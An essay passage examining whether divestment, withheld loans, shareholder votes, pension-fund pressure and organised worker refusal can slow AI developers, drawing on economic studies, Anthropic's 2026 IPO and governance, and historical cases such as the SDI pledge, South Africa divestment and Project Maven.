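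The evidence on bank loans is more encouraging for people who want to withhold money. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee, in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2022), studied banks that had promised to stop financing coal. Coal companies that depended on the stricter banks borrowed less than other coal companies, did not fully replace the lost loans with funding from elsewhere, and were more likely to close coal plants.

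Loans differ from shares in ways that could explain this. A bank that refuses a loan withholds money from the company itself. Loans also come due, so a company has to keep going back to its lenders. There are also far fewer large banks than shareholders. Coal was in decline as well, which made other lenders less willing to take over the lending. An AI developer would probably find it easier to replace a bank that turned it down, because AI is not in decline.

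Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue's *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023) suggests that a successful boycott could backfire. They compared how heavily polluting "brown" companies and clean "green" ones responded when raising money became more or less expensive. Green companies hardly changed, since they had little pollution to cut. Brown companies polluted more when capital became more expensive and less when it became cheaper. Their explanation is that a company short of money prefers whatever pays off soonest, which for a polluter means running its old plant harder and putting off investment in a cleaner one.

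### Would a squeezed developer cut safety first?

If AI developers behave like Hartzmark and Shue's polluters, making it harder for them to raise money could make them more dangerous. They might favor selling access to a more capable model, which brings in revenue within months, over research on how to control a future superintelligence, which may never bring in any.

Contracts also limit what a developer can cut. Anthropic has signed deals that require it to spend about $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months (Condon, 2026, *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount*). It can't easily cancel these deals, so if money ran short, it would find it easier to cut spending it hadn't yet committed to, such as new safety research.

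But safety spending is probably too small to cover a large shortfall. Suppose a developer plans to spend $70 billion on computing and $2 billion on safety research, but is 5%, or $3.6 billion, short. Even if it halves the safety budget, it must still cut $2.6 billion from computing, which is nearly 4% of that budget. AI progress might then slow by a couple of weeks a year, but the company would lose half its safety research. Someone worried about an AI takeover would probably think that wasn't worth it. If the developer cut both budgets by 5% instead, the boycott would look much better.

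Nobody seems to have direct evidence on which of these would happen. It is a bad sign that OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power it was promised, even while investors were giving the company plenty of money. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay less than two weeks after its shares started trading, and a company with $81 billion of new money can more easily afford to wait than one that is running out. A developer short of money would have a reason to keep the safety work that helps sell its products and to drop research into more distant dangers.

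The worry is much weaker for an investor who thinks that all developers are dangerous and that their safety research does little good. If the investor is right, a boycott puts little of value at risk.

### Funding rounds, share offerings and debt

Investors can withhold money from a developer most directly in the primary market, where the company itself receives what they pay for shares. Even there, Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusing has much effect if a project looks profitable, because plenty of others will fund it. Tallinn made the same argument about Anthropic's first large round. The argument is least convincing for a very young company, because only a few people may have heard of it and fewer still may understand it well enough to invest. Carpendale, reviewing the evidence on divestment, expects stronger direct effects in markets such as angel investing, where individuals back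 start-ups.

Anthropic's stock market debut was the opposite case. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Wall Street still can't price AI* that the company planned to sell its shares at between $70 and $78, and demand was strong enough for it to charge $83. The shares opened 34% higher, at about $111, so some buyers would have paid more than the offer price. Anyone who refused to buy on principle left more shares for them.

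A boycott big enough to lower the offer price would have reduced the amount the company raised. The offering raised $81 billion at $83 a share, so each dollar off the price would have removed almost $1 billion, about five days' worth of the computing Anthropic has agreed to pay for over the next year. The shares slipped below $83 the following week, but the company already had the money by then, so the new shareholders took the loss.

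Refusing to buy shares could matter more when demand is weak, because a company struggling to find its last few buyers has no others waiting to replace those who refuse. Condon notes that nearly 400 companies went public in the US in 2021 but only 71 the next year, after investors became fearful. Firmus, an Australian data centre company, cancelled its offering in October 2026 because investors were nervous.

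Refusing to lend may work better than refusing to buy shares. Anthropic owes $6.2 billion, which is small beside its spending plans, but many of the companies that build and rent out data centres rely heavily on loans. CoreWeave, which buys chips and rents them to developers, lost 15.5% of its value in one day in October over fears that it could not borrow enough money cheaply. Dow Jones' *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) quotes Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies, who says investors worry that NVIDIA, which has helped to finance several of these companies, will stop doing so. That decision could have a larger effect than a million savers withholding their money.

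But withholding money from the weakest borrowers might help the strongest developers. Wood thinks that if the most speculative buyers of computing disappear, the price should fall for everyone else. A developer with plenty of cash could then buy more computing.

Investors' opinions can affect the largest technology companies more as these companies borrow or sell shares to cover their spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on such things than their businesses brought in. This spending has made it out of date to assume, as many people did until recently, that the largest technology companies have so much cash that their share prices hardly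 matter. A widely quoted piece of advice from 2023, which comes up in the forum discussion *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, made an exception for most of them on these grounds.

### Should a small saver sell an index fund?

Most savers who own shares in AI companies hold them through index funds. Writing in June 2026, Levine expected the main indexes to add SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI soon after they listed (*Opting Out of the AI Boom*, 2026). Index funds must then buy the shares at any price. The funds may buy from other investors rather than from the company, but a company that is about to list can sell its shares for more if everyone knows the funds will have to buy them. Levine wondered why nobody offers an index fund without AI.

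In 2026, two people argued on an online forum about whether someone who fears AI should own such a fund. The critic calculated that a one in eight chance of AI killing 8 billion people amounts to a billion expected deaths. Total investment in AI so far was under $2 trillion, so the critic concluded that each $2,000 contributed to AI was about as bad as killing one person.

The other person, who planned to keep investing, thought this ignored what happens when somebody buys a share. If one investor puts in money, the company needs less from others, so the total rises by much less than that investor's contribution. This saver estimated that more than 10% of the S&P 500's value was in companies that would use extra money to build leading AI models. But one person's savings had only a tiny effect on those companies' share prices, and the returns would pay for more time to work on AI safety.

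The critic replied that one person's investment encourages others to invest. That may well be true of a famous backer in a funding round, but it is hard to believe of an anonymous purchase of an index fund. The critic also conceded that buying second-hand shares is not really investment in the economic sense, and that a private person's trades have very little direct effect. By the end, they mainly disagreed about whether a person who fears AI needs a strong reason before contributing to it at all.

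In an older forum thread, *Ethical AI investments?*, one commenter tried to estimate the effect. He assumed that selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares would lower the price by one cent for a month. He then guessed that a $200 fall in the share price, which was then about $300, would add two percentage points to Microsoft's borrowing costs. On $60 billion of debt, a one-cent fall would add $60,000 a year in interest, or $5,000 for the month. If a tenth of Microsoft's spending went on AI, the sale would cut AI spending by $500, though he admitted that his margin of error was larger than that.

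These two rough estimates can be combined. Suppose a saver has $10,000 in an index fund, with $1,000 of it in companies that build leading models. At the commenter's ratio, selling that $1,000 cuts AI spending by $1.67. If the companies would have put all of the money into AI, which is closer to how they behave now, the cut is about $17. At $2,000 of AI spending per expected death, the sale prevents between 0.0008 and 0.008 expected deaths. The benefit is small, but the sale may cost the saver little if a similar fund without AI is available.

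A saver who pays $20 a month for a chatbot gives its developer $240 a year. Some of that covers the cost of running the model, but the developer receives the money directly. Cancelling the subscription would therefore probably cost the developer more than selling the fund would.

Even the $17 might be too high, because professional investors may cancel out small trades. They decide what a share is worth and buy when the price falls below that, so a saver's sale moves the price only briefly. Carpendale found that studies of divestment usually detect short-term effects on prices but not long-term ones. But another commenter pointed out that small investors own over 40% of Tesla and seem to have affected its price. Index funds never buy a share because it looks cheap, so as they grow, less money may be available to correct prices.

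Christiano's *Analyzing divestment* (2019) makes a better case for selling a little. It argues that the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective for what it costs, because an investor with a well-balanced portfolio loses almost nothing by holding slightly less of one company, while the company loses in proportion to what the investor sells. The ratio of benefit to cost gets worse as the portfolio becomes lopsided. This is a reason to hold somewhat less AI stock than the market does, but the benefit is still tiny, even though it is large relative to the cost.

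Whether it is wrong to profit from a company one considers reckless is a separate question. Another commenter in the older thread thought the consequences gave little reason to sell, but still saw something wrong with making money from actions that might destroy humanity.

### How did investors react to the warnings?

A boycott would be easier to start if investors shared the fears of people like Coxon. Two days after Coxon resigned, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked market professionals about the warnings from Anthropic. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit rating agency S&P, said "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might help AI companies, because if models are that dangerous, businesses and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves.

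Others were more worried, but about political and business risks rather than dying. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic. Mark Malek, an investment chief at the brokerage Siebert, worried about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that once wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's value.

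The warnings did not stop Anthropic from going public. In October, The Irish Times (2026), in *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’*, described a fear that too many new shares were coming to market at once. The market rose when Anthropic published its prospectus later that month, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* (Lim, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported that in September Sam Altman had called a listing of OpenAI "ill-advised", but that was a company choosing not to sell shares, not investors refusing to buy them.

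This makes investors who refuse to buy shares very easy to replace. If most investors ignore the risk of extinction, and a few count it as a reason to buy, a seller who fears extinction will easily find a buyer.

### Did the fall in AI shares slow developers down?

AI shares did fall heavily that autumn, but for other reasons. They lost more than $6 trillion between 30 September and 6 November, according to MSCI figures reported by International Business Times. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost over $1 trillion, partly because investors thought the technology giants were spending too much. The worst day came two days after the midterm elections, when Morningstar's index of US AI companies dropped more than 9%. Laidley attributes the drop to the victories of Democrats who had campaigned against data centres in states such as Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

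The fall is a rough test of what a successful boycott might do. That one-day drop was almost 40 times the price change that Berk and van Binsbergen found when a company joined the ethical index. Yet on the same day, Alphabet announced a $17 billion data centre project in Wyoming. Two weeks later, Anthropic completed its record offering. On 20 November, with shares still falling, Wood said there was no compelling evidence yet of a slowdown in spending.

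It is too early to conclude that share prices don't matter. Developers had signed contracts for much of this spending long before, so a cut might take a year or more to show up. Weaker companies such as Firmus have already felt the effects. If shares stay low, developers will also have to give staff more of them as pay and will raise less from each new share they sell.

But the fall does show that developers can absorb, at least for a few months, a much larger shock than any boycott by worried savers is likely to produce. Voters set off its worst day by electing people who might stop data centres from being built. An investor who wants to make AI developers' shares less attractive might therefore do more by voting or donating to a campaign than by selling.

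## Do investors have more influence if they keep their shares?

An investor who sells her shares gives up the votes that come with them. If she keeps them, she can vote for more caution and try to persuade other shareholders to do the same. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compared these strategies in an economic model and found that voting does more good than selling as long as most investors care at least slightly about other people.

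Their example is pollution. Each company can stay dirty, which does harm *h* to the world, or pay *d* to become clean. Cleaning up makes the world better off if *h* is larger than *d*. Investors want money, but some also care about other people, and λ (lambda) measures how much. An investor whose λ is 0 is purely selfish, while one whose λ is 0.01 would give up one cent to make others a dollar better off.

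### Why voting usually beats selling

Suppose the shareholders hold a binding vote on whether their company should clean up. A woman who owns a fraction *s* of the company would pay that fraction of the cost, and the other shareholders would pay the rest. She votes for the clean-up if

λ × [*h* − (1 − *s*) × *d*] > *s* × *d*

The left side is what everyone else gains, weighted by how much she cares about them, and the right side is what she loses. If she owns only a tiny part of the company, the right side is almost zero. She will then vote to clean up whenever *h* is larger than *d*, even if she cares very little about other people.

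Broccardo and her colleagues apply this to a choice that the chemical company DuPont faced in 1984. It could release a toxic chemical called PFOA into the Ohio River or spend $19 million to burn it. DuPont released it, and an analysis of court documents later estimated the harm at $350 million. The table shows the conditions under which two hypothetical shareholders would have voted to burn it.

| Shareholder | Own cost | Net gain to everyone else | Votes to burn it if λ is above |
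| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of 20% of DuPont | $3.8 million | $335 million | 0.01 |
| Saver with $500,000 spread across the US stock market | $0.19 | $331 million | 0.0000000006 |

The large owner may vote differently from the saver even if she is no more selfish, because she faces a bill of $3.8 million and the saver faces one of 19 cents. Finance professors often welcome large shareholders because they monitor managers, but in this model large shareholders are the most likely to vote for pollution.

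Selling works through the share price. If some investors will hold only clean companies, some managers will clean up to attract them, though other investors undo part of the effect by buying the dirty shares. If a fraction μ (mu) of investors refuse to hold dirty shares, the number of companies out of *N* that become clean is

μ*N* − μ(1 − μ)*K*

*K* is larger when cleaning up is expensive and when other investors readily buy the shares that some refuse to buy. If there are 100 companies, *K* is 50, and 10% of investors refuse, only five or six companies clean up. If *K* is 120, none do.

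Investors who boycott also pay for it themselves, because clean companies earn less. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody with a λ below about 0.04 would join a boycott. That threshold is roughly 70 million times the λ at which the small saver would vote to burn the chemical. A vote works more like a tax, because once the majority has decided, every shareholder pays, including those who voted against it.

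### When selling works better, and when it backfires

If most investors are purely selfish, the others lose every vote, so only selling their shares can achieve anything. Suppose 40% of investors care enough to boycott dirty companies and 60% don't care at all. With 100 companies and *K* at 50, the boycott would make 28 companies clean, while voting would change none. The 28 is still fewer than the 40 that would match the boycotters' share of investors.

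A boycott can also push companies into clean-ups that cost more than they are worth. Suppose burning the chemical cost $19 million but prevented only $18 million of harm. Shareholders who weighed both would vote against it. A boycott might still make some companies do it, because what an investor gives up by boycotting has no simple relation to what the clean-up costs society. This can happen only if some investors care about strangers at least three-quarters as much as about themselves, so the danger seems remote. Voters could make a similar mistake if they considered only the harm, for example by supporting a pause in AI without considering the cures it might delay.

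The model leaves out a more ordinary way that selling can backfire. Suppose people who would vote for caution own 52 of a company's 100 shares. If they sell ten to people who would vote against it, the cautious side loses 58 to 42. A company can lose its cautious shareholders in the same way it loses its cautious staff.

However, a public boycott can change what people care about, which the model takes as fixed. In *Exit vs. Voice*, a shorter account of their work, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales accept that exit is better than voice at this and at putting social pressure on selfish people. They add that a boycott can be effective at this whether or not its cause is good.

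### Would shareholders vote for caution at an AI developer?

For an AI developer, cleaning up might mean pausing training until outside evaluators are satisfied. In the model, everyone knows how much harm a company does, but real investors disagree sharply about the danger from AI. Some of the market professionals who spoke to Peck dismissed the idea of an AI apocalypse. Even a shareholder who cares a great deal about other people will vote against a pause if she thinks the danger is imaginary.

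Pollution also differs from AI because one company's clean-up doesn't make another company dirtier. A developer that pauses could lose customers and researchers to a less careful rival, which would cancel some of the benefit. This risk matters less to someone who owns shares in several developers through an index fund, since she would want them all to slow down together. In the model, a diversified investor who supports one worthwhile clean-up would support them all, because the costs and benefits grow in proportion to each other.

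Shareholder voting suits AI better than it suits pollution in one respect. The model assumes that each polluter's harm is spread so thinly that no investor notices her own share. An AI takeover could kill the shareholders, so even a purely selfish shareholder who believes the warnings has a reason to vote for caution.

The biggest problem with the argument for keeping shares is that it assumes shareholders get a binding vote. Shareholder proposals at US companies are usually only advisory, so the board can ignore one that passes. At most AI developers, ordinary shareholders couldn't pass one anyway.

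### Who controls the votes?

Under the structure Anthropic set out in October 2026, each share sold to the public has one vote. But *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that Founder LLC holds a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes. The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei and six other co-founders, who would win even if every other shareholder voted against them.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic set up the trust to protect its mission. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) reports that the trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days.

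Public shareholders have almost no say, but the model gives some reason to favor the trust. A trustee who owns no shares loses no money if the company slows down, so her incentives are like those of the small saver in the DuPont case. The founders' incentives are worse. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now worth about $1 trillion. If a long pause cut that by 10%, a founder who owned 2% of the company would lose $2 billion, while a saver who owned a hundred-millionth of it would lose $1,000. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce the founder's loss to $400 million. The pledge weakens their financial reason to race but doesn't reduce their power, because they can give the shares away and keep their votes.

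Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The Irish Times expected it to become the most valuable company of this kind (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders who together own at least $2 million of a listed company's stock can sue directors for failing to strike that balance. But judges defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it, so a lawsuit would be a weak way to stop a training run.

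| Company | Who controls the votes | What other shareholders can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors; seven founders have 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else | Ask questions, or sue in narrow circumstances |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with ten votes each, have just over half | Embarrass the founders, but not outvote them |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has about 61%, with about 13% of the shares | The same |
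| Microsoft | Nobody; each share has one vote | Win a vote, if the large fund managers agree |
| OpenAI | Its nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors | Negotiate privately; the public cannot buy shares on a stock exchange |

A shareholder vote that cannot succeed can still show what other shareholders think. If Zuckerberg casts 61% of the votes against a proposal, it can get at most 39%. A proposal that gets 25% has won almost two-thirds of the remaining votes. He can ignore that, but his directors and staff will see it.

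Microsoft fits the economists' model best. It trains its own AI models and owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Even so, index funds own much of Microsoft's stock, and the fund managers usually cast the votes. Some managers now let savers choose a voting policy. A saver worried about AI could check whether her fund offers this for free in a few minutes.

The foundation's board holds the influence at OpenAI. As a member of that board, Paul Christiano has more formal power over OpenAI than a saver could get by buying shares in any of these companies.

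### New York City's request to Anthropic

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, oversees the pension funds of the city's teachers, police officers, firefighters and other workers. On 14 October 2026 he wrote to Dario Amodei, asking Anthropic to delay selling shares to the public. AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) reports that he cited growing concern about safety and security. Levine pointed out that Amodei himself wanted the industry to slow down. He argued that this caution should also apply to when Anthropic went public, according to 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026), a Chinese news report.

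New York City's comptroller wanted Anthropic to delay its IPO until it had fully and openly addressed its own concerns about safety, governance and development. The city had little to bargain with. Its funds held less than $10 million in Anthropic through private markets, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. That was at most about 0.003% of the $330 billion he oversaw for more than 750,000 people, a total reported in 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). His financial argument, according to the same report, was that a catastrophic safety failure after the listing could badly damage the share price.

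The day after the letter's date, Anthropic announced that it had given METR the kind of access employees have. Amodei had already promised this in September, so it probably wasn't a concession. By 16 October the company had also contacted the comptroller, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). It still filed for the offering ten days later.

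In early November, the Dubai newspaper البيان reported in *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) that the comptroller had repeated his warnings. It also noted that Anthropic's prospectus says the company may slow or stop development if the risks of continuing exceed its safeguards. This disclosure could help Anthropic if it ever pauses, because shareholders who lost money would find it hard to argue that they hadn't been warned.

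Trading began on 19 November, so the request had failed. If the city's funds had planned to invest 1% of their money in the offering and then refused, they would have withheld $3.3 billion, about 4% of what Anthropic raised. With so many other buyers, this would hardly have affected the company. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports critics' view that being a public company will now test Anthropic's commitment to safety.

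In May 2026, before SpaceX's own listing, the New York City comptroller and the heads of two other large public pension systems, in New York State and California, objected to how the company planned to divide up control. The NYC Comptroller's office (2026) said that the three investors together managed more than $1 trillion and called the plan the most favourable to management ever seen at that scale. Unlike Anthropic, SpaceX did not reply, according to Bloomberg (2026), and investors had already asked for more shares than it was selling. Bloomberg also reports that the governance was a dealbreaker for some funds, such as AkademikerPension, a Danish fund with $25 billion, a third of what SpaceX was trying to raise.

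These letters may do more at companies where the pension funds already own shares with equal votes. In *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026), a February interview, the comptroller said he would join other states' treasurers in pressing US companies. He had just pushed Palantir, which sells data and AI software, to hold an independent human rights inquiry. Such a coalition could have influence at Microsoft or Amazon that it cannot have at SpaceX.

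### Proposals about profit, and a purchase on principle

SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, has been more persistent. Its page *Artificial Intelligence* lists letters it sent on 21 October asking Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, which were helping to sell Anthropic's shares, to postpone the offering. On 10 November the group urged investors to be careful, and on 30 November it filed shareholder proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

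The group acknowledges on the same page that AI may pose an existential risk, but its proposals are about money. It asks each company to report how much revenue its AI products bring in and how much they would need to bring in to earn a competitive return on its spending. These are reasonable questions that even shareholders who dismiss the risk of extinction could support. Poor results might lead investors to press for fewer data centres, which would slow AI developers too, but good results could attract even more money. Either way, the reports would not show whether a developer can control its models.

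Proposals about the ethics of AI can also attract substantial support. In 2024, an AFL-CIO proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won more than a third of votes. Broccardo and her colleagues report that a fifth of environmental and social proposals won majorities in 2021, up from 3% in 2016, although support has fallen a long way since then. As far as I can tell, no proposal asking a developer to stop training a dangerous model has come close to passing.

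Three foundations took the opposite approach and bought shares in a company they approved of. The Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought 250,000 Anthropic shares for $7.5 million in 2024, according to *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026). They thought Anthropic's mission matched their own and set it apart from AI companies that cared only about profit, which is a version of the careful-developer argument.

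The seller was the bankrupt estate of FTX, which was raising money to repay its creditors. Anthropic therefore received nothing, and the purchase helped it mainly as an endorsement. The stake was far too small to give the foundations much influence, but by October 2026 its value had risen about 50-fold, to roughly $375 million. Selling the shares and spending the proceeds on making AI safer would probably do much more than the foundations' votes could.

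### What can a pension fund do on ethical grounds?

A foundation can invest according to its mission, but the trustees of a pension fund have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to manage the money carefully and in the members' interests. For private employers' pension plans in the US, the Supreme Court held in 2014 that this means the members' financial interests. A trustee of such a plan could avoid a developer because an accident or a lawsuit might ruin it, but not give up returns simply because she thought its work was wrong. Regulators have traditionally let trustees choose on ethical grounds between investments that look equally good financially, though successive administrations have changed how freely they can do so.

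State law governs public funds such as New York City's, and it varies. Florida requires its public funds to consider only financial factors. In 1989, Maryland's highest court let Baltimore order its pension funds to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa, because the cost to the funds was very small. In New York, workers sued because three of the city's funds decided to sell their fossil fuel shares. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 because the workers would get the same pensions however the investments performed.

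By the Maryland court's reasoning, a fund could probably refuse to hold Anthropic, because leaving out one company costs a diversified investor very little. Leaving out everything linked to AI, which is around a third of the US stock market, would be much harder to justify. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, concluded in 2014 that trustees could act on an ethical concern if they had good reason to think that the members shared it and if the decision did not risk significant financial harm.

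Keeping shares and voting on ethical grounds costs a fund less than selling them, but it can still get trustees into legal trouble. In 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had been disloyal to its employees by letting BlackRock, which managed some of their retirement money, use its shareholder votes to pursue social and environmental aims. The judge later awarded no damages because the employees had not shown that they lost any money.

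Trustees have a stronger case for caution if they can give a financial reason for it, as the comptroller did. Some investors argue that large pension funds always have such a reason, because they are "universal owners" with a stake in nearly every company, and a disaster caused by one developer would hurt all their other holdings.

Suppose a fund has $330 billion, including $3.3 billion in one developer, and a reckless release would raise the developer's value by 20% but add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that halves the value of everything the fund owns. The fund would gain $660 million from its shares in the developer but lose $1.65 billion on average from the extra risk, so it should vote against the release. A founder with the same $3.3 billion stake and no other investments would also gain $660 million, but would lose only $16.5 million on average.

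The same reasoning is a much weaker argument for slowing down the whole industry. If AI-linked shares are 35% of the fund and a slowdown cuts their value by 10%, the fund loses about $11.6 billion. The slowdown would have to reduce the chance of the disaster by 7 percentage points to be worth that loss on financial grounds alone. A pessimist like Christiano might think that possible, but most trustees would not.

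Fund managers also have a personal reason to ignore this kind of risk. Their employers usually judge them against other managers, so a manager who missed a year of rising AI shares would look worse immediately, while a disaster that halved everyone's investments would not make any one manager look worse than the rest. The calculation also leaves out the risk to pension fund members' lives. A trustee may consider damage to members' pensions, but it is much less clear that the law lets her consider the possibility that a disaster would kill them.

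## When has organised refusal changed what companies or governments do?

A company can usually replace one worker or shareholder who refuses, but may find it much harder to replace hundreds who refuse together. Four earlier attempts at organised refusal are documented well enough to compare.

| Case | Who refused | What they withheld | What they asked for | What happened | What else could explain it |
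| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile-defence pledge, 1985–86 | Nearly 7,000 scientists and graduate students | Research for the programme | An end to public and congressional support for it | Spending grew, but by less than the president wanted | Technical doubts and budget deficits |
| South Africa divestment, 1970s to 1990 | Universities, churches, pension funds, cities and states | Investment in companies that operated there | Companies to leave, and an end to apartheid | Roughly 200 US companies left, Congress passed sanctions, and apartheid ended in the early 1990s | Revolt inside the country, bankers' fear of losses, and the end of the Cold War |
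| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000 petitioners, about a dozen of whom resigned | A little labour, with the threat of more | An end to the project, and a ban on building warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and published limits on military AI | The contract was small and the publicity was bad |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Nothing yet, but they threatened to leave | Sam Altman's return and the board's resignation | Altman returned within days and most of the board left | Pressure from Microsoft and other investors |

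### Scientists who refused "Star Wars" money

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a system to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Critics called it Star Wars. Two years later the Pentagon began recruiting university researchers, received about 3,000 inquiries, and called the academic response overwhelming. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In the text, which the American Physical Society reproduces, they also said they hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting the programme.

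After a year the organisers had 6,500 signatures, 3,700 from faculty and 2,800 from graduate students. Supporters and opponents of SDI agreed that the protest probably wouldn't cripple the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The total later reached nearly 7,000 and included almost 60% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. The Pentagon still had plenty of applicants, and defence contractors and government laboratories did most of the work. Many signers also gave up nothing, because they worked in areas such as the study of distant galaxies and would never have applied for the money.

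The signers could have refused the money quietly, as the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out, so a key motive for the petition was to send Congress a message. Every year, Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, but spending still rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to about $3.6 billion in 1988. In January 1988, the magazine Science for the People ran an article about the boycott with the optimistic subtitle "How scientists are stopping SDI".

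Congress had other reasons to doubt SDI. In a survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists for the Union of Concerned Scientists, opponents of the programme outnumbered supporters by nearly two to one, and in 1987 an expert panel concluded that laser weapons needed at least another decade of research. The pledge probably added to these doubts, but nobody can say how much.

### Divestment from South Africa

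Supporters of divestment most often cite the campaign against apartheid. By the late 1980s, around 150 US colleges and many cities and states had sold at least some of their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examined how share prices moved when institutions sold, when legislators applied pressure, and when companies withdrew. It found little discernible effect on the companies or on South Africa's own financial markets. One reason was that South Africa made up a tiny part of most of these companies' business.

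Lenders had a much clearer effect. In the summer of 1985, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The rand fell sharply, and in September the government froze repayments on about $14 billion of debt. Activists had pressed Chase for years, but the bank acted just after the government declared a state of emergency, and it seems to have been worried mainly about losing its money.

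The campaign also clearly succeeded politically. In October 1986 Congress overrode Reagan's veto and imposed sanctions, by 313 votes to 83 in the House and 78 to 21 in the Senate. Campaigners had spent years making apartheid an issue in American towns and universities, so they seem to deserve a good deal of credit for that vote.

They deserve less credit for the end of apartheid itself. Black South Africans had made the country increasingly hard to govern through strikes and protests, and the collapse of communism made white leaders less afraid of the African National Congress. Some corporate withdrawals also changed little. General Motors and IBM, for example, sold their businesses to local managers, who kept selling the companies' products.

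### Two victories for technology workers

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on Maven and promise never to build warfare technology. The number of signatories eventually passed 4,000. On 1 June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when the work ended the following March. A week later, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

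The protest is the most plausible reason Google gave in, since the company had been hoping for more military work. But giving in cost Google little money. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million to Google, under 0.01% of its parent company's revenue that year, although managers expected it to grow. The protest also affected the use of AI in war much less than it affected Google, since the Pentagon carried on with Maven and Palantir became its main contractor.

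In a letter dated 20 November 2023, OpenAI staff told the directors who had fired Sam Altman to reinstate him and resign. Otherwise, the signers said, they might move to a new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. That promise made the threat believable because they would have lost little by leaving. The board could also meet their demands quickly. Two days later OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

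Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, and staff had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But the staff's threat to leave was probably decisive, because a company whose staff have all left is worth very little. This is an uncomfortable precedent for people who want more caution, because the staff used their power to defeat the board, whose job was to restrain the company.

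### Alexander Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Alexander Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, tried to use the power of a few people instead of thousands. The details come from his own essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He says little about his private conversations and warns that readers cannot verify his account of them.

Turner began in January 2026, after federal officers killed two people during immigration operations and he learned that Google's cloud services reached the agencies involved. He decided against a petition because Google had already ignored a large one. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten stars might be enough, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace.

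He then decided he might need only one person, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who helped lead Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. Dean had criticised the immigration crackdown, and in 2018 he had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

The campaign soon had a second target. In February the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and allow "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep military contractors from using its products. Turner expected Google to accept the same terms and set out to stop it from doing so.

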